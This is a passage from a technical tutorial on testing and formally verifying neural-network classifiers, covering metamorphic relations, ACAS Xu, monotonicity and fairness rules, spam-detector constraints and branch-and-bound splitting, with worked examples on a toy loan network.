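The neural network for COMPAS violated 7 of its 12 properties. The properties are relations that the network is expected to satisfy, so the "bugs" in the table are violations of those expectations, not coding faults. The violations can still be useful for training. For the moon-landing simulation, Christakis and colleagues ran training ten times normally and ten times with frequent starts from situations in which the tests had found a violation. They then paired the runs and compared the policy with the fewest bugs from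 each. The second method did better in eight of the ten pairs and equally well in the other two.

### False properties that passed every test

Apart from the four properties about features that the models barely used, two properties had no violations in tests of any model. The results of Christakis and colleagues show that both properties are false, although the researchers suggest that the training data was enough to make them hold.

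The COMPAS properties come in pairs. One property in each pair is that raising a number, such as felonies, should not lower the risk rating. The other is that lowering the number should not raise the rating. Both rule out the same thing, namely two otherwise identical people of whom the one with more felonies gets the lower rating. If one property is false, so is the other. But the tests of the neural network gave very different results for the two:

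| Feature | Bugs found by raising it | Bugs found by lowering it |
|---|---|---|
| Felonies | 42.9 | 0 |
| Misdemeanours | 619.7 | 4.0 |
| Prior offences | 0.5 | 0 |
| Other crimes | 289.0 | 3.0 |
| Being a violent repeat offender (yes or no) | 0.9 | 0 |

The two remaining properties concern lowering felonies and no longer being a violent repeat offender. The decision tree also violated their counterparts, so both properties are false for both models.

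The tests missed this because the harness always starts from a real record in the test set. When it adds felonies to a real record and finds a bug, the second record is invented. Removing those felonies from the second record would reveal the same bug, but the harness never starts from an invented record.

If 50,000 independent tests find no violation, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.006% of the tests this harness could generate would find one. This bound doesn't apply to input pairs that the harness can't generate.

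### Combining relations

Metamorphic relations can be combined. If transformations S and T each preserve the class, then applying S and then T must preserve it too, as long as the result of S meets T's precondition. Relations with a direction combine in the same way. In the loan network, raising either income or savings never hurts an applicant, so raising both never does.

Relations that require a different class don't combine like this. With two classes, changing the class twice restores the original, but with three or more, the final class could be the original or another one.

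A combined relation saves time because a tester can check two transformations with two runs instead of three. A violation proves that at least one of the original relations is false, but doesn't show which one. The combined relation can also hold when the originals fail. For instance, swapping income and savings twice restores every applicant's original values, so the answer never changes, even though a single swap changes it for a quarter of applicants.

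Repeating a transformation can also make a reasonable relation absurd. A classifier should still label a handwritten 6 as a 6 after a 5-degree rotation, but 36 such rotations turn it into a 9. The same kind of chain of small steps made the simplest global robustness formula useless. Limiting the total rotation avoids this problem.

*Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* (Zhu and Bayley, 2021) describes a tool called Morphy that combines transformations automatically. It keeps the transformations separate from the checks on the outputs, so testers can reuse either part. Morphy can also use the classifier's latest output to choose the next input, searching for pairs of inputs that are very close together but belong to different classes. These pairs map out the decision boundary.

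### Discovering relations automatically

Li and colleagues call coming up with relations the main obstacle to metamorphic testing, because it takes knowledge of the subject and because teams rarely reuse each other's relations. Existing tools search for relations by mining software projects, evolving candidate formulas, or prompting a language model.

Zheng and colleagues reviewed 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with language models, and found that the number of such studies grew rapidly after 2024. Some use a language model to propose relations from requirements, documentation or source code. Others use one to write the code that transforms inputs, or to run the whole cycle of generating tests, checking results and refining relations.

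The meaning of a violation depends on where the relation came from. Relations taken from the requirements describe what people want, while those inferred from a program's behaviour describe what it already does, including its faults. For example, a tool that analysed only the loan network's outputs could find that halving income and savings always leads to rejection, but the bank may never have wanted this.

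NOETHER, the method of Li and colleagues, derives metamorphic relations from the mathematical structure of a family of programs. Experts describe that structure, such as its symmetries or orderings, and an algorithm then works out which patterns of relations follow. One application is to neural networks designed to treat rotated inputs alike. For such a network, "rotation does not change the class" follows from the design, so it is a necessary relation and a violation points to a coding fault.

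The derivation is limited by the quality of the experts' description, and it misses some relations. Li and colleagues give two known relations from nuclear reactor physics that their method cannot derive, although both can be stated in terms of the structure it starts from. They do not claim that it finds more faults on average than existing tools, and they tested it on only five real faults. They also exclude some kinds of program, including the reward models that developers train on human judgements to score a language model's answers.

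## Which rules about behaviour can be proved for all inputs?

Two of the rules that Christakis and colleagues tested with NOMOS were false but passed every test. A sound verifier would not have proved them. Rules about behaviour come from knowledge of the task, such as how aircraft collide or what a spammer can afford.

### An aircraft rule in full

ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft, originally used a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes. Engineers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines ten properties for these networks and checks them with a new verifier.

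Each network takes five numbers:

- ρ, the distance in feet to the other aircraft, called the intruder;
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians;
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians;
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds in feet per second.

Each ACAS Xu network gives a score to "clear of conflict" and to weak and strong turns in each direction. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, whereas most classifiers choose the class with the highest. There is one network for each combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

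Property 3 covers an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching:

for all ρ, θ, ψ, v_own, v_int: if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

The verifier took about eight hours in total to prove this for all 42 networks the property covers. The property excludes three networks, which handle cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and vertical separation will last at least another 60 seconds.

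The proof covers only about one forty-millionth of the networks' input range. In the situations it covers, the aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second and are less than a second from meeting. Property 7 covers the whole range and requires one network never to advise a strong turn when vertical separation is large, but the verifier ran out of time before deciding whether this holds.

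Two other properties failed. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. It was false for 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. In the counterexample to property 8, a network's output differed from the lookup table's, and the plan was to retrain that network.

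### Rules that compare two inputs

Monotonicity means that raising one feature never lowers the score. For a score F and a feature j, the formula is

for all x, x': if x_j ≤ x'_j and x_i = x'_i for every other feature i, then F(x) ≤ F(x').

The loan network satisfies this for both inputs, because neither term of f = x1 + max(x1, x2) falls when income or savings rise. Raising either input therefore never turns "accept" into "reject".

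The condition on the other features is easy to forget. The monotonicity formula in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* orders the two inputs' values of one feature but doesn't constrain the others. Two inputs with the same value of that feature must then have the same score, so the score can't depend on any other feature. The loan network fails this version for income. Going from (0.4, 0.9) to (0.5, 0) raises income but lowers f from 1.3 to 1, because savings fall.

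Once we have proved monotonicity, we can prove some other properties with a single run of the network, because a monotone score is lowest where every feature is lowest. For incomes from 0.7 to 0.9 and savings from 0.1 to 0.3, a run at (0.7, 0.1) gives f = 1.4, which proves that the network accepts everyone in this box. Interval bounds gave a lower limit of only 1.2.

Stability limits how much the score can change when one feature takes any other value:

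for all x, x': if x_i = x'_i for every feature i except j, then |F(x) − F(x')| ≤ c.

There is no ε, so the feature can move across its whole range. For savings, the loan network satisfies this with c = 1. A smaller c fails because f rises from 0 to 1 when an applicant with no income goes from no savings to the maximum.

Global fairness requires that changing only a protected attribute, such as gender, never changes the class. If s is the protected attribute and x contains all other features, the formula is

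for all x, s, s': class(x, s) = class(x, s').

*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* gives a common version in which the other features may also differ by up to ε. When ε is above 0, this version has the same flaw as the simplest formula for global robustness, because a series of small steps, each switching the gender, can link any two applicants. The paper again solves this by requiring high confidence in one of the two answers.

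A classifier that never receives the protected attribute satisfies the fairness formula automatically, even if other features reveal it. If women in some town have lower savings than men, the loan network may reject women more often without violating the formula.

### Why tables are easier than pixels

Each feature in a table has a meaning, so a formula can describe "the same person with a different gender" by changing one value, whereas no fixed pixel in a photograph stores a person's gender. The domain of tabular data is also easier to describe. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, give the example of weekly working hours between 1 and 100. Many combinations of such values describe a possible person, while few grids of pixels form a realistic image.

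Tabular data also gives the verifier fewer variables than images do. A rule about two inputs requires two copies of the classifier, but if the inputs differ in only one feature, the copies share all the others. With 15 features, the verifier searches over 16 numbers, compared with 1,568 for two independent images of 784 pixels each.

But a small number of features doesn't guarantee an easy proof. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that checking ReLU networks for monotonicity or counterfactual fairness is co-NP-complete, as is checking them for local robustness.

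Even in tabular data, changing one feature while holding the others fixed can produce an impossible input. For example, a Twitter account can hardly double its total number of tweets while its age and its tweets per day stay the same.

### Rules based on an attacker's costs

*Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) defines rules for classifiers that detect spam and other attacks. Local robustness around test examples is a weak guarantee here, because attackers can choose inputs unlike any in the test set. An epsilon-ball also describes attackers' options badly, because a spammer can post fewer links for free but has to pay for an account with many followers.

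To measure such costs, Chen and colleagues analysed 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts on an underground forum. Accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for longer names. Prices also rose with the number of followers. The researchers therefore required that the spam score never rise with the number of followers and never fall with the length of the name. A spammer has to spend money to lower the score through either feature.

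They call a feature low-cost if changing it takes no significant time, effort or money. Eight of the 15 features in their data on Twitter accounts are low-cost, including the number of tweets and the length of the profile description. The table shows the five properties they defined and the settings they chose for these accounts.

| Property | Requirement | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Raising a feature never moves the score in the wrong direction | Six features |
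| Stability | Changing a low-cost feature moves the score by at most c | c = 8 |
| High confidence | An account classified as spam with a probability of at least δ stays spam when low-cost features change | δ = 0.98, one feature at a time |
| Redundancy | To escape such a classification, an attacker must change features in several groups | δ = 0.98, two of four groups |
| Small neighbourhood | If no feature moves by more than ε standard deviations, the score moves by at most c·ε | ε = 0.1, c = 50 |

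The redundancy property partly solves the problem of impossible changes. It covers a spammer who changes both total tweets and tweets per day, because the two features belong to the same group.

The high-confidence property, which inspired the confidence-based version of global robustness, stops spam from passing as legitimate but doesn't stop a small change from turning a legitimate account into suspected spam.

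Monotonicity does not guarantee that a confident rejection will survive a change to an easily manipulated input. Suppose loan applicants can borrow money for a day to inflate their savings. The loan network, which is monotone in both inputs, rejects the applicant at (0.01, 0) with a confidence of 0.727, close to its maximum of 0.731. If the applicant raises savings to 1, f becomes 1.01 and the network accepts. Anyone with some income can get a loan this way.

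How useful the guarantees are depends on their settings. If the sigmoid function turns scores into probabilities, a probability of 0.98 corresponds to a score of about 3.9. A stability limit of 8 would allow one cheap change to lower that score to −4.1, a probability below 0.02. The high-confidence property rules this out. But none of the five properties guarantees that an account classified as spam with a probability of 0.98 will still be classified as spam if its owner changes cheap features in two groups, for example by posting fewer links and rewriting the profile.

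### Alternating between fitting and repair

The classifier of Chen and colleagues is a list of clauses, each of which adds a number to the score if all its conditions hold. Their simplest example detects websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. One clause adds −1.99 if a site doesn't use WebAssembly, which runs code quickly in a browser, and has at most one web worker, a kind of background task. The rule is that more web workers never lower the score. Training proceeds as follows:

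1. A standard program for learning decision trees adds a tree to improve accuracy, without regard to the rule. Each path through the tree becomes a clause.
2. A verifier searches for two inputs that violate the rule. It represents each condition and clause by a variable that is 0 or 1, which turns the search into an integer linear program.
3. If it finds a counterexample, the program turns it into a constraint. In the example, a site with one worker scores higher than the same site with three. The first site triggers a clause with value R1 and the second a clause with value R2, so the constraint is R1 ≤ R2.
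4. The program retrains the classifier for one pass through the data, subject to all constraints collected so far, and returns to step 2.
5. When the verifier finds no more violations, the program adds the next tree.

Conditions such as "at most one worker" jump between true and false, so retraining temporarily replaces them with smooth functions. The verifier checks the classifier after the original conditions are restored, so its proof doesn't depend on how closely the smooth functions match them.

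The program reports failure if the constraints contradict each other. This can't happen with the five properties above, because their constraints only limit differences between scores, and a classifier whose clauses all add 0 satisfies them. Such a classifier would be useless, so the practical risk is that the constraints reduce accuracy.

### What the rules cost

The table gives the results on 4,000 test accounts from Twitter. The true positive rate is the share of spam accounts that the classifier catches, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate accounts that it wrongly flags.

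| Classifier | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision trees (XGBoost) | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| Repaired for monotonicity | 83.2% | 3.2% |
| Repaired for stability | 86.0% | 2.1% |
| Repaired for high confidence | 86.1% | 2.6% |
| Repaired for redundancy | 85.5% | 3.2% |
| Repaired for small neighbourhood | 83.9% | 2.5% |
| Repaired for all five | 81.6% | 2.4% |

Satisfying all five properties lowered the true positive rate by 5.4 percentage points and raised the false positive rate by 0.1 points, which Chen and colleagues call a modest impact. However, the share of spam that gets through rose from 13.0% to 18.4%, an increase of about 40%. Some of the loss may be due to this classifier's smaller size, because it had six rounds of added trees and the ordinary one had ten. Training the repaired classifiers on this dataset took a median of 29 hours, compared with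 one minute for ordinary trees.

These figures measure the drawbacks of the rules but not their benefit. The test accounts are a random sample of the same data, so they don't include spammers who adapted to the classifier.

Deleting the low-cost features can reduce detection far more than repairing the classifier does. On a dataset of spam links, ordinary trees caught 99.0% of the spam, the classifier repaired for high confidence caught 97.6%, and trees without the low-cost features caught 79.9%.

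### Classifiers that are monotone by construction

A designer can also choose a classifier that cannot violate a rule. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) describes networks that use the absolute value of each weight. If the activation functions never decrease, raising an input can't lower any neuron's value, so this rule doesn't need to be proved after training.

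This restriction excludes many good classifiers. The loan network is monotone even though its second neuron has a weight of −1 for savings. Replacing this weight with 1 turns f into 2·(x1 + x2), and the network then accepts everyone whose income and savings add up to more than 0.5.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) points out that ReLU networks without negative weights can compute only convex functions. At the midpoint between two inputs, a convex function is never above the average of its values at those inputs. Suppose a bank wants to accept applicants whose income and savings both exceed 0.5 and reject everyone else, using a network that accepts scores above 1. The network must reject (0.4, 1) and (1, 0.4), so neither can score above 1. Their midpoint, (0.7, 0.7), then can't score above 1 either, so the network rejects someone the bank wants to accept. The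 paper proposes a different architecture that can approximate monotone functions in general.

In the Twitter experiment, decision trees with a built-in monotonicity constraint caught 86.7% of spam accounts with a false positive rate of 2.7%, better on both measures than the classifier repaired for monotonicity. A neural network without negative weights caught only 78.3%, compared with 86.4% for an ordinary network. But repair can enforce rules for which no such construction is available, and several of them at once.

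### How often do networks pass a fairness proof?

Zhang and Sun cite an earlier study that tried to verify global fairness for 25 classifiers. It found counterexamples for 19, reached no decision on the other six, and proved none fair.

A single counterexample makes the formula false. Suppose we add 0.001 to f in the loan network for men only. A man with an income of 0.4998 and no savings then gets the loan, with f = 1.0006, while a woman with the same finances has f = 0.9996 and doesn't. The formula is therefore false, even though the change affects fewer than one in a thousand applicants if they are spread evenly over the square.

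*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* reports proofs for some small networks. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, proofs for a credit-risk network took about 10 seconds for gender and 11 for age. For a COMPAS network, the paper also reports counterexamples for ethnicity even at a threshold of 0.99. A proof succeeded at 0.999 after almost three hours, but it covers only people whom the network classifies with at least that confidence.

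Zhang and Sun try to avoid the problem by starting from a fair network and keeping it fair during training. A verifier proved their starting networks fair on six datasets, taking 2 to 38 minutes for each. These proofs were relatively easy because the networks did not yet have to be accurate. During training, the program sometimes replaces the protected attribute with a random value so that the updates do not favour any group on average.

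Only running a verifier on the finished network could establish global fairness, although they conclude that no further verification is needed. Their theorem shows only that an updated network is "expected to be" fair, and the argument relies on approximations for small updates. Global fairness requires equality for every input, so even a tiny deviation breaks it, as the example with 0.001 shows.

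### When rules conflict

Rules can contradict each other even if any two of them are compatible. Suppose a bank adopts these three:

- Reject anyone with no income and savings below 0.1.
- Accept anyone with savings above 0.9.
- Never change the answer because of savings alone.

A classifier that rejects everyone satisfies the first and third rules, and one that accepts everyone satisfies the second and third. The first two rules are compatible because they concern different applicants. But no classifier satisfies all three, because the first two require it to reject (0, 0) and accept (0, 1), and these applicants differ only in savings.

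A rule can also conflict with the data. If the records show that an applicant at (0.4, 0.3) repaid a loan and one at (0.5, 0.3) did not, a classifier that is monotone in income can't match both labels. Missing one of them may be an improvement if the second applicant defaulted because of an unexpected illness. But if people with higher incomes tend to take out larger loans and default more often, the rule prevents the classifier from learning a real pattern.

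## How is a property split into pieces that a verifier can check?

Many of the properties in the earlier sections can't be given to a verifier directly. A typical verifier takes one network, a range of values for each input, and a simple condition on the outputs. But a rule about two loan applicants involves two runs of the network, and a rule about ten classes involves many comparisons between scores. Even a property that the verifier accepts may be too hard to prove in one step because the verifier's bounds are too loose. In these cases, people replace the property with several smaller ones or rewrite it in a form that the verifier can handle.

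### When a split is valid

Suppose we want to prove that every input with property P has an output with property Q. We can choose narrower conditions P_1 to P_n and prove Q under each of them. This proves the original property if the cases cover P:

for all x: if P(x), then P_1(x) or ... or P_n(x).

The cases must together cover every input that satisfies P. If they leave a gap, every query can succeed while the property is false. Cases may overlap, which only repeats some work. They may also include inputs outside P, but then a counterexample counts only if it satisfies P.

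When a property concerns pairs of inputs, it is easy to split the inputs into groups that miss some pairs. Suppose we check the simplest global robustness formula, with ε = 0.02, on loan applicants with no savings, for whom f is twice the income. We split them into those with incomes up to 0.5 and those with incomes above 0.5. The network rejects everyone in the lower group and accepts everyone in the upper group, so the formula holds within each group. It is still false overall, because applicants with incomes of 0.49 and 0.51 get different answers, and neither group contains both of them. If we extend the lower group to incomes of 0.52, every pair at most 0.02 apart falls within one of the groups, and a verifier can find the counterexample.

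*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) splits a query into cases that together contain exactly the original query's inputs. A proof of every case therefore proves the original query, and a counterexample to any case is also a counterexample to the original query.

We can also split the postcondition Q. If it consists of conditions joined by "and", we can prove each one separately. This doesn't work for conditions joined by "or". For example, every applicant is accepted or rejected, but neither outcome holds for every applicant.

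### Splitting by class

Local robustness requires the score of the correct class to stay above every other score. With ten classes, this means nine comparisons joined by "and", so a verifier can handle them as nine queries. Each query asks for an input in the ball where one particular wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one. The network is robust if all nine queries are UNSAT, and a single SAT answer refutes the property.

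Bounding the difference between two scores is better than bounding each score separately. Suppose the scores are x + 0.1 and x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The first score is always 0.1 higher, but separate bounds can't prove that it is higher because the ranges, 0.1 to 1.1 and 0 to 1, overlap. Deng and colleagues therefore bound the difference directly, as if the network had a final layer that subtracts one score from the other.

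A single query can sometimes check a property that involves several classes. One of the ACAS Xu properties requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score in certain situations. A counterexample must give it a score no higher than each of the other four, and one query can include all four conditions. A counterexample to local robustness needs only one of the nine wrong classes to score at least as high as the correct class, so each wrong class is a separate case.

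Properties of two runs need more cases. If a property requires two inputs to have the same class, a violation gives one input some class i and the other a different class j. With ten classes, there are 10 × 9 = 90 such ordered pairs. If the property treats the two inputs alike, swapping them turns (i, j) into (j, i), so only 45 pairs need checking. This is true of the symmetric version of confidence-based robustness. The original version requires confidence in only one of the two inputs, so it needs all 90.

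### Joining two runs into one

Self-composition places two copies of a network side by side so that a tool designed to check one run can check a property of two. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* defines the result as a function that takes the pair (x, x') and returns (f(x), f(x')). The copies have the same weights and no connections between them. A single run of the joined network contains both runs of the original, so an ordinary precondition can relate the two inputs and an ordinary postcondition can relate the two outputs.

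For example, the swap relation requires the loan network to give the same answer when an applicant's income and savings trade places. The query for a counterexample is:

- a1 and a2 lie between 0 and 1
- b1 = a2 and b2 = a1
- f(a1, a2) > 1
- f(b1, b2) ≤ 1

The answer is SAT. One counterexample is a = (0.6, 0), for which the two values of f are 1.2 and 0.6. We don't need a second query for an applicant whose rejection turns into an acceptance, because that is the same pair of applicants in the opposite order.

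Some verifiers accept only a range for each input, so they can't handle the condition b1 = a2. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* solves this by placing a small extra network in front of the two copies. For the swap relation, this network takes a1 and a2 and outputs a1, a2, a2 and a1. For global robustness, it takes an input x and a list of changes, each between −ε and ε. It applies the changes to x, moves any value outside the domain back to the edge, and outputs both x and the changed input. In both cases, the network can produce every permitted pair of inputs and no others.

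Another small network at the end turns the condition on the outputs into a single number, which is at least 0 exactly when the condition holds. For the swap relation, we can use

max(1 − f(a), f(b) − 1).

At a = (0.6, 0), this is the larger of −0.2 and −0.4, which is negative, so the relation fails. (The result is 0 when f(b) is exactly 1, so ties at the threshold need separate treatment.) The network can compute this maximum with ordinary neurons, since max(u, v) = ReLU(u − v) + v. The weights of these extra networks are chosen by hand, rather than trained, to represent the conditions exactly.

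### Turning a property into local robustness

Many verification tools and nearly all attacks were written for local robustness. In 2021, David Shriver and co-authors showed how to reduce more general properties to sets of local robustness problems, so robustness attacks can also be used to search for counterexamples to those properties.

We can do this by hand for the loan network's property that f never exceeds 2.5. The square of all applicants is the L-infinity ball of radius 0.5 around the applicant (0.5, 0.5). We add an output layer that gives the class "satisfied" a score of 2.5 and the class "violated" a score of f, with ties going to "satisfied". The original property then holds exactly when the new classifier outputs "satisfied" throughout the ball. If the inputs had ranges of different lengths, an extra layer in front could rescale them.

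The new problem has the form of a local one, but its ball contains the whole domain. The reduction allows more tools to be used without making the proof easier.

### Splitting the inputs into regions

Bounds are usually tighter on a smaller set of inputs. Interval bounds for the loan network add the maximum of x1 + x2, which is 2, to the maximum of x1 − x2, which is 1. The resulting upper bound of 3 is too high to prove f ≤ 2.5.

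Cutting the square into two halves can fix this, but only if we cut the right input:

| Region | Highest x1 + x2 | Highest x1 − x2 | Upper bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings from 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Savings from 0.5 to 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Income from 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Income from 0.5 to 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Splitting the range of savings in half is enough to prove the property. Splitting the range of incomes in half instead proves it for the lower incomes but doesn't improve the bound for the higher ones.

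Splitting savings into thinner strips brings the bound closer to the true maximum of 2. Strips of width w give a bound of 2 + w, so proving f ≤ 2.2 takes five strips. No finite number of strips proves f ≤ 2, even though f never exceeds 2.

Region splitting works best when a network has few inputs or when the property varies only a few numbers, such as an angle of rotation.

### Splitting on the sign of a neuron

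The bounds are loose because ReLU bends at 0, though it is linear on either side. A neuron is called unstable if its input can have either sign. We can split the problem at such a neuron into two cases, one where its input is at least 0 and one where it is below 0. These cases cover every possibility.

The method with which Athavale and colleagues got a range of 0 to 3 for f shows how much this helps. It uses zonotopes, which are sets of values that are symmetric around a centre. The method writes each value in the network as a fixed number plus multiples of shared unknowns, each of which lies between −1 and 1. Income is 0.5 + 0.5·e1 and savings are 0.5 + 0.5·e2, so the inputs of the two neurons are

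x1 + x2 = 1 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2

x1 − x2 = 0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2.

ReLU leaves the first unchanged. For the second, the method uses a new unknown e3 to describe the position within the straight band that replaces ReLU:

0.5 + 0.25·e1 − 0.25·e2 + 0.5·e3.

Adding the two neurons gives 1.5 + 0.75·e1 + 0.25·e2 + 0.5·e3, which lies between 0 and 3. The upper bound of 3 is too high to prove f ≤ 2.5. The band is taller than necessary, and halving its height would lower the upper bound to exactly 2.5. That would prove f ≤ 2.5 but not f ≤ 2.2.

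Now split on the sign of x1 − x2:

- If x1 ≥ x2, ReLU leaves x1 − x2 unchanged. The sum is 1 + e1, because e2 cancels out, and its maximum is 2.
- If x1 < x2, the second neuron outputs 0. The sum is 1 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2, and its maximum is again 2.

This proves f ≤ 2.5, and even f ≤ 2, which no number of strips could do. The split would not have helped interval bounds, which treat the two neurons as independent and would still give 2 + 1 = 3 in the case x1 ≥ x2.

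### Branch and bound

Branch and bound is the automatic version of this procedure. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, describe it as follows:

1. A fast but incomplete method computes a lower bound on how far the network is from violating the property. If this number is positive, the property is proved.
2. Otherwise, the program picks an unstable neuron and creates two subproblems, one for each sign of its input.
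3. It applies the same steps to each subproblem until every one has a positive number.

For f ≤ 2.5, the number is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 before the split and 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 in each case after it. The subproblems form a tree, with the original problem at the root.

The process must end because a network has finitely many neurons. Once the sign of every neuron is fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program can find its exact minimum or maximum. If the property fails in this linear case, the counterexample is real. Branch and bound can therefore be complete even though the method it uses at each step is incomplete.

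A split usually improves the bound, but not always. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts the slope of its linear bounds separately for each subproblem, and sometimes finds a worse slope after a split. Ren and colleagues examined the trees of subproblems for five networks and found that the bound never got worse on 72.3% to 98.8% of the paths from root to leaf, depending on the network. A worse bound on a subproblem doesn't invalidate the proof, because the bound for the larger problem still applies to all its parts.

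The bounds mostly improve along a path, so a program can split on several neurons at once and skip the subproblems in between. If the proof succeeds, the program can go back and look for a shorter path. Ren and colleagues report that this method reduced average verification time by 17% to 30% on 500 problems with handwritten digits and small photographs.

### Why two separate bounds are not enough

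Self-composition lets an ordinary verifier handle two runs, but the resulting bounds can be loose. If two loan applicants' incomes and savings each differ by at most 0.1, their values of f differ by at most 0.2. But a verifier that bounds the two copies separately gets a range of at least 0 to 2 for each, so it can't rule out a difference of 2. Separate ranges omit the fact that a high value in one copy requires a high value in the other.

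We can recover this information by tracking the difference between matching neurons. Let d1 be the difference in income and d2 the difference in savings, both between −0.1 and 0.1. The first neuron's input is never negative, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and the neuron's two outputs differ by exactly d1 + d2. The second neuron's inputs differ by d1 − d2. ReLU can shrink this difference but can't enlarge or reverse it, so the second neuron's outputs differ by some number r between 0 and d1 − d2. The difference in f is d1 + d2 + r.

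If we use only the range of each term, both d1 + d2 and r lie between −0.2 and 0.2, which gives a limit of 0.4. A linear band that contains all possible values of r gives

r ≤ 0.5·(d1 − d2) + 0.1,

so the difference in f is at most 1.5·d1 + 0.5·d2 + 0.1, or 0.3. This is much better than 2 but still above the true limit.

We can now split on the sign of the *difference* d1 − d2:

- If it is at least 0, then r is at most d1 − d2, and the difference in f is at most 2·d1, or 0.2.
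- If it is at most 0, then r is at most 0, and the difference in f is at most d1 + d2, which is again 0.2.

The same argument with the applicants exchanged gives a lower limit of −0.2. Two cases are enough to prove the exact result, while splitting on the sign of the second neuron in each copy could take four cases.

TwoSafe also tracks the difference between the two copies. Athavale and colleagues point out that this helps only if the bounds for the copies and for their difference share the same unknowns.

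### SABRE

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABRE, a tool that splits on these differences automatically. SABRE first runs RaVeN, an earlier verifier that tracks differences but never splits. If RaVeN fails, SABRE estimates how much each possible split would tighten the final bound and picks the most promising one. It then solves a linear program for each case.

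Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems. The task in each was to determine whether one output can change by more than δ when no input changes by more than ε. For comparison, they wrote two versions of the tool that split on the signs of individual neurons instead. The table shows how many problems RaVeN solved and how many more each form of splitting solved.

| Benchmark | Problems | RaVeN alone | Added by splitting on individual neurons (two versions) | Added by SABRE |
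|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 12 / 9 | 67 |
| Handwritten digits, fully connected network | 156 | 31 | 23 / 27 | 54 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | 156 | 23 | 6 / 8 | 27 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 158 | 10 | 28 / 31 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 24 / 23 | 33 |

RaVeN solved 115 of the 817 problems and SABRE solved another 204, which left 498 open. The choice of split matters a great deal, since the program solved only 116 problems beyond RaVeN's when it picked differences at random.

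SABRE did worse than individual splits on CIFAR-10, mainly at the smallest distance. For ε = 1/256, it added 5 problems, while each of the other versions added 16. For ε = 3/256, it added 8, while the others added 4 each. Fukuda and colleagues explain that small input differences lead to small differences between neurons, so splitting on those differences gains little. The CIFAR-10 network also has many more unstable neurons than the other convolutional networks.

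SABRE is incomplete because some uncertainty can remain even after it has split on every difference. Suppose a neuron's input is 0.2 higher in one copy than in the other. The outputs are equal if the inputs are −0.2 and 0, but differ by 0.2 if the inputs are 0 and 0.2. The input difference has the same sign in both cases, so splitting on the sign doesn't separate them. Fukuda and colleagues suggest combining both kinds of split but leave open how a program should choose between them.

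The results on images are also less global than the property's name suggests, because both inputs must lie in a small box around one image, differing from it by at most 12/256 in each pixel. A proof covers all pairs in that box and no others.

### How the number of cases grows

Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases. The loan network has one, so two cases are enough. With 30 unstable neurons there can be about a billion combinations of signs, and with 300 there can be about 2 × 10^90.

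The number of unstable neurons depends on the precondition as well as on the network. Fukuda and colleagues varied how many inputs could change in a problem with 2,068 neurons across two copies of the network. When an eighth of the inputs could change, about 17 neurons were unstable on average, giving about 130,000 possible combinations of neuron states. When all the inputs could change, the average rose to about 406 unstable neurons, giving about 10^122 combinations.

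Branch and bound rarely has to visit all these combinations, because it stops splitting a case once the bound is good enough. Ren and colleagues report trees of 163 to 2,535 subproblems for their five networks. In the worst case, though, it may still have to visit them all, because the problem is NP-complete.

Combining different kinds of split multiplies the number of queries. If a two-run property has 90 pairs of classes and we cut the domain into 100 regions, there are 9,000 queries before we split on any neuron.

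Some perturbation sets have a huge number of cases from the start. Deng and colleagues consider an attacker who can change any five pixels of a 28-by-28 image to any value. There are about 2.4 × 10^12 ways to choose the five pixels, and allowing a sixth multiplies this number by about 130.

A verifier can check fewer cases if each case covers many of these choices. For example, there are six ways to choose two pixels from pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8. The three groups {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} contain all six pairs, so three proofs are enough if each allows every pixel in its group to change. But each proof is harder because it covers more images. Deng and colleagues use samples to estimate which group sizes will take the least time, and split a group further only if its proof fails. With five changed pixels, they verified 87.2% of the candidate problems for fully connected networks, compared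 with 42.5% for the best earlier tool. For convolutional networks, they verified 85.9%, compared with 61.4%.

### Conditions at a hidden layer

All the splits so far keep the whole network in every case. Another approach is to cut the network itself between two layers. We choose a condition C on the values at the cut, often called a contract, and prove two things:

- If the input satisfies P, the values at the cut satisfy C.
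- If the values at the cut satisfy C, the output satisfies Q.

The two proofs together establish the original property. Each involves only part of the network, and we can reuse the second for any other precondition that guarantees condition C.

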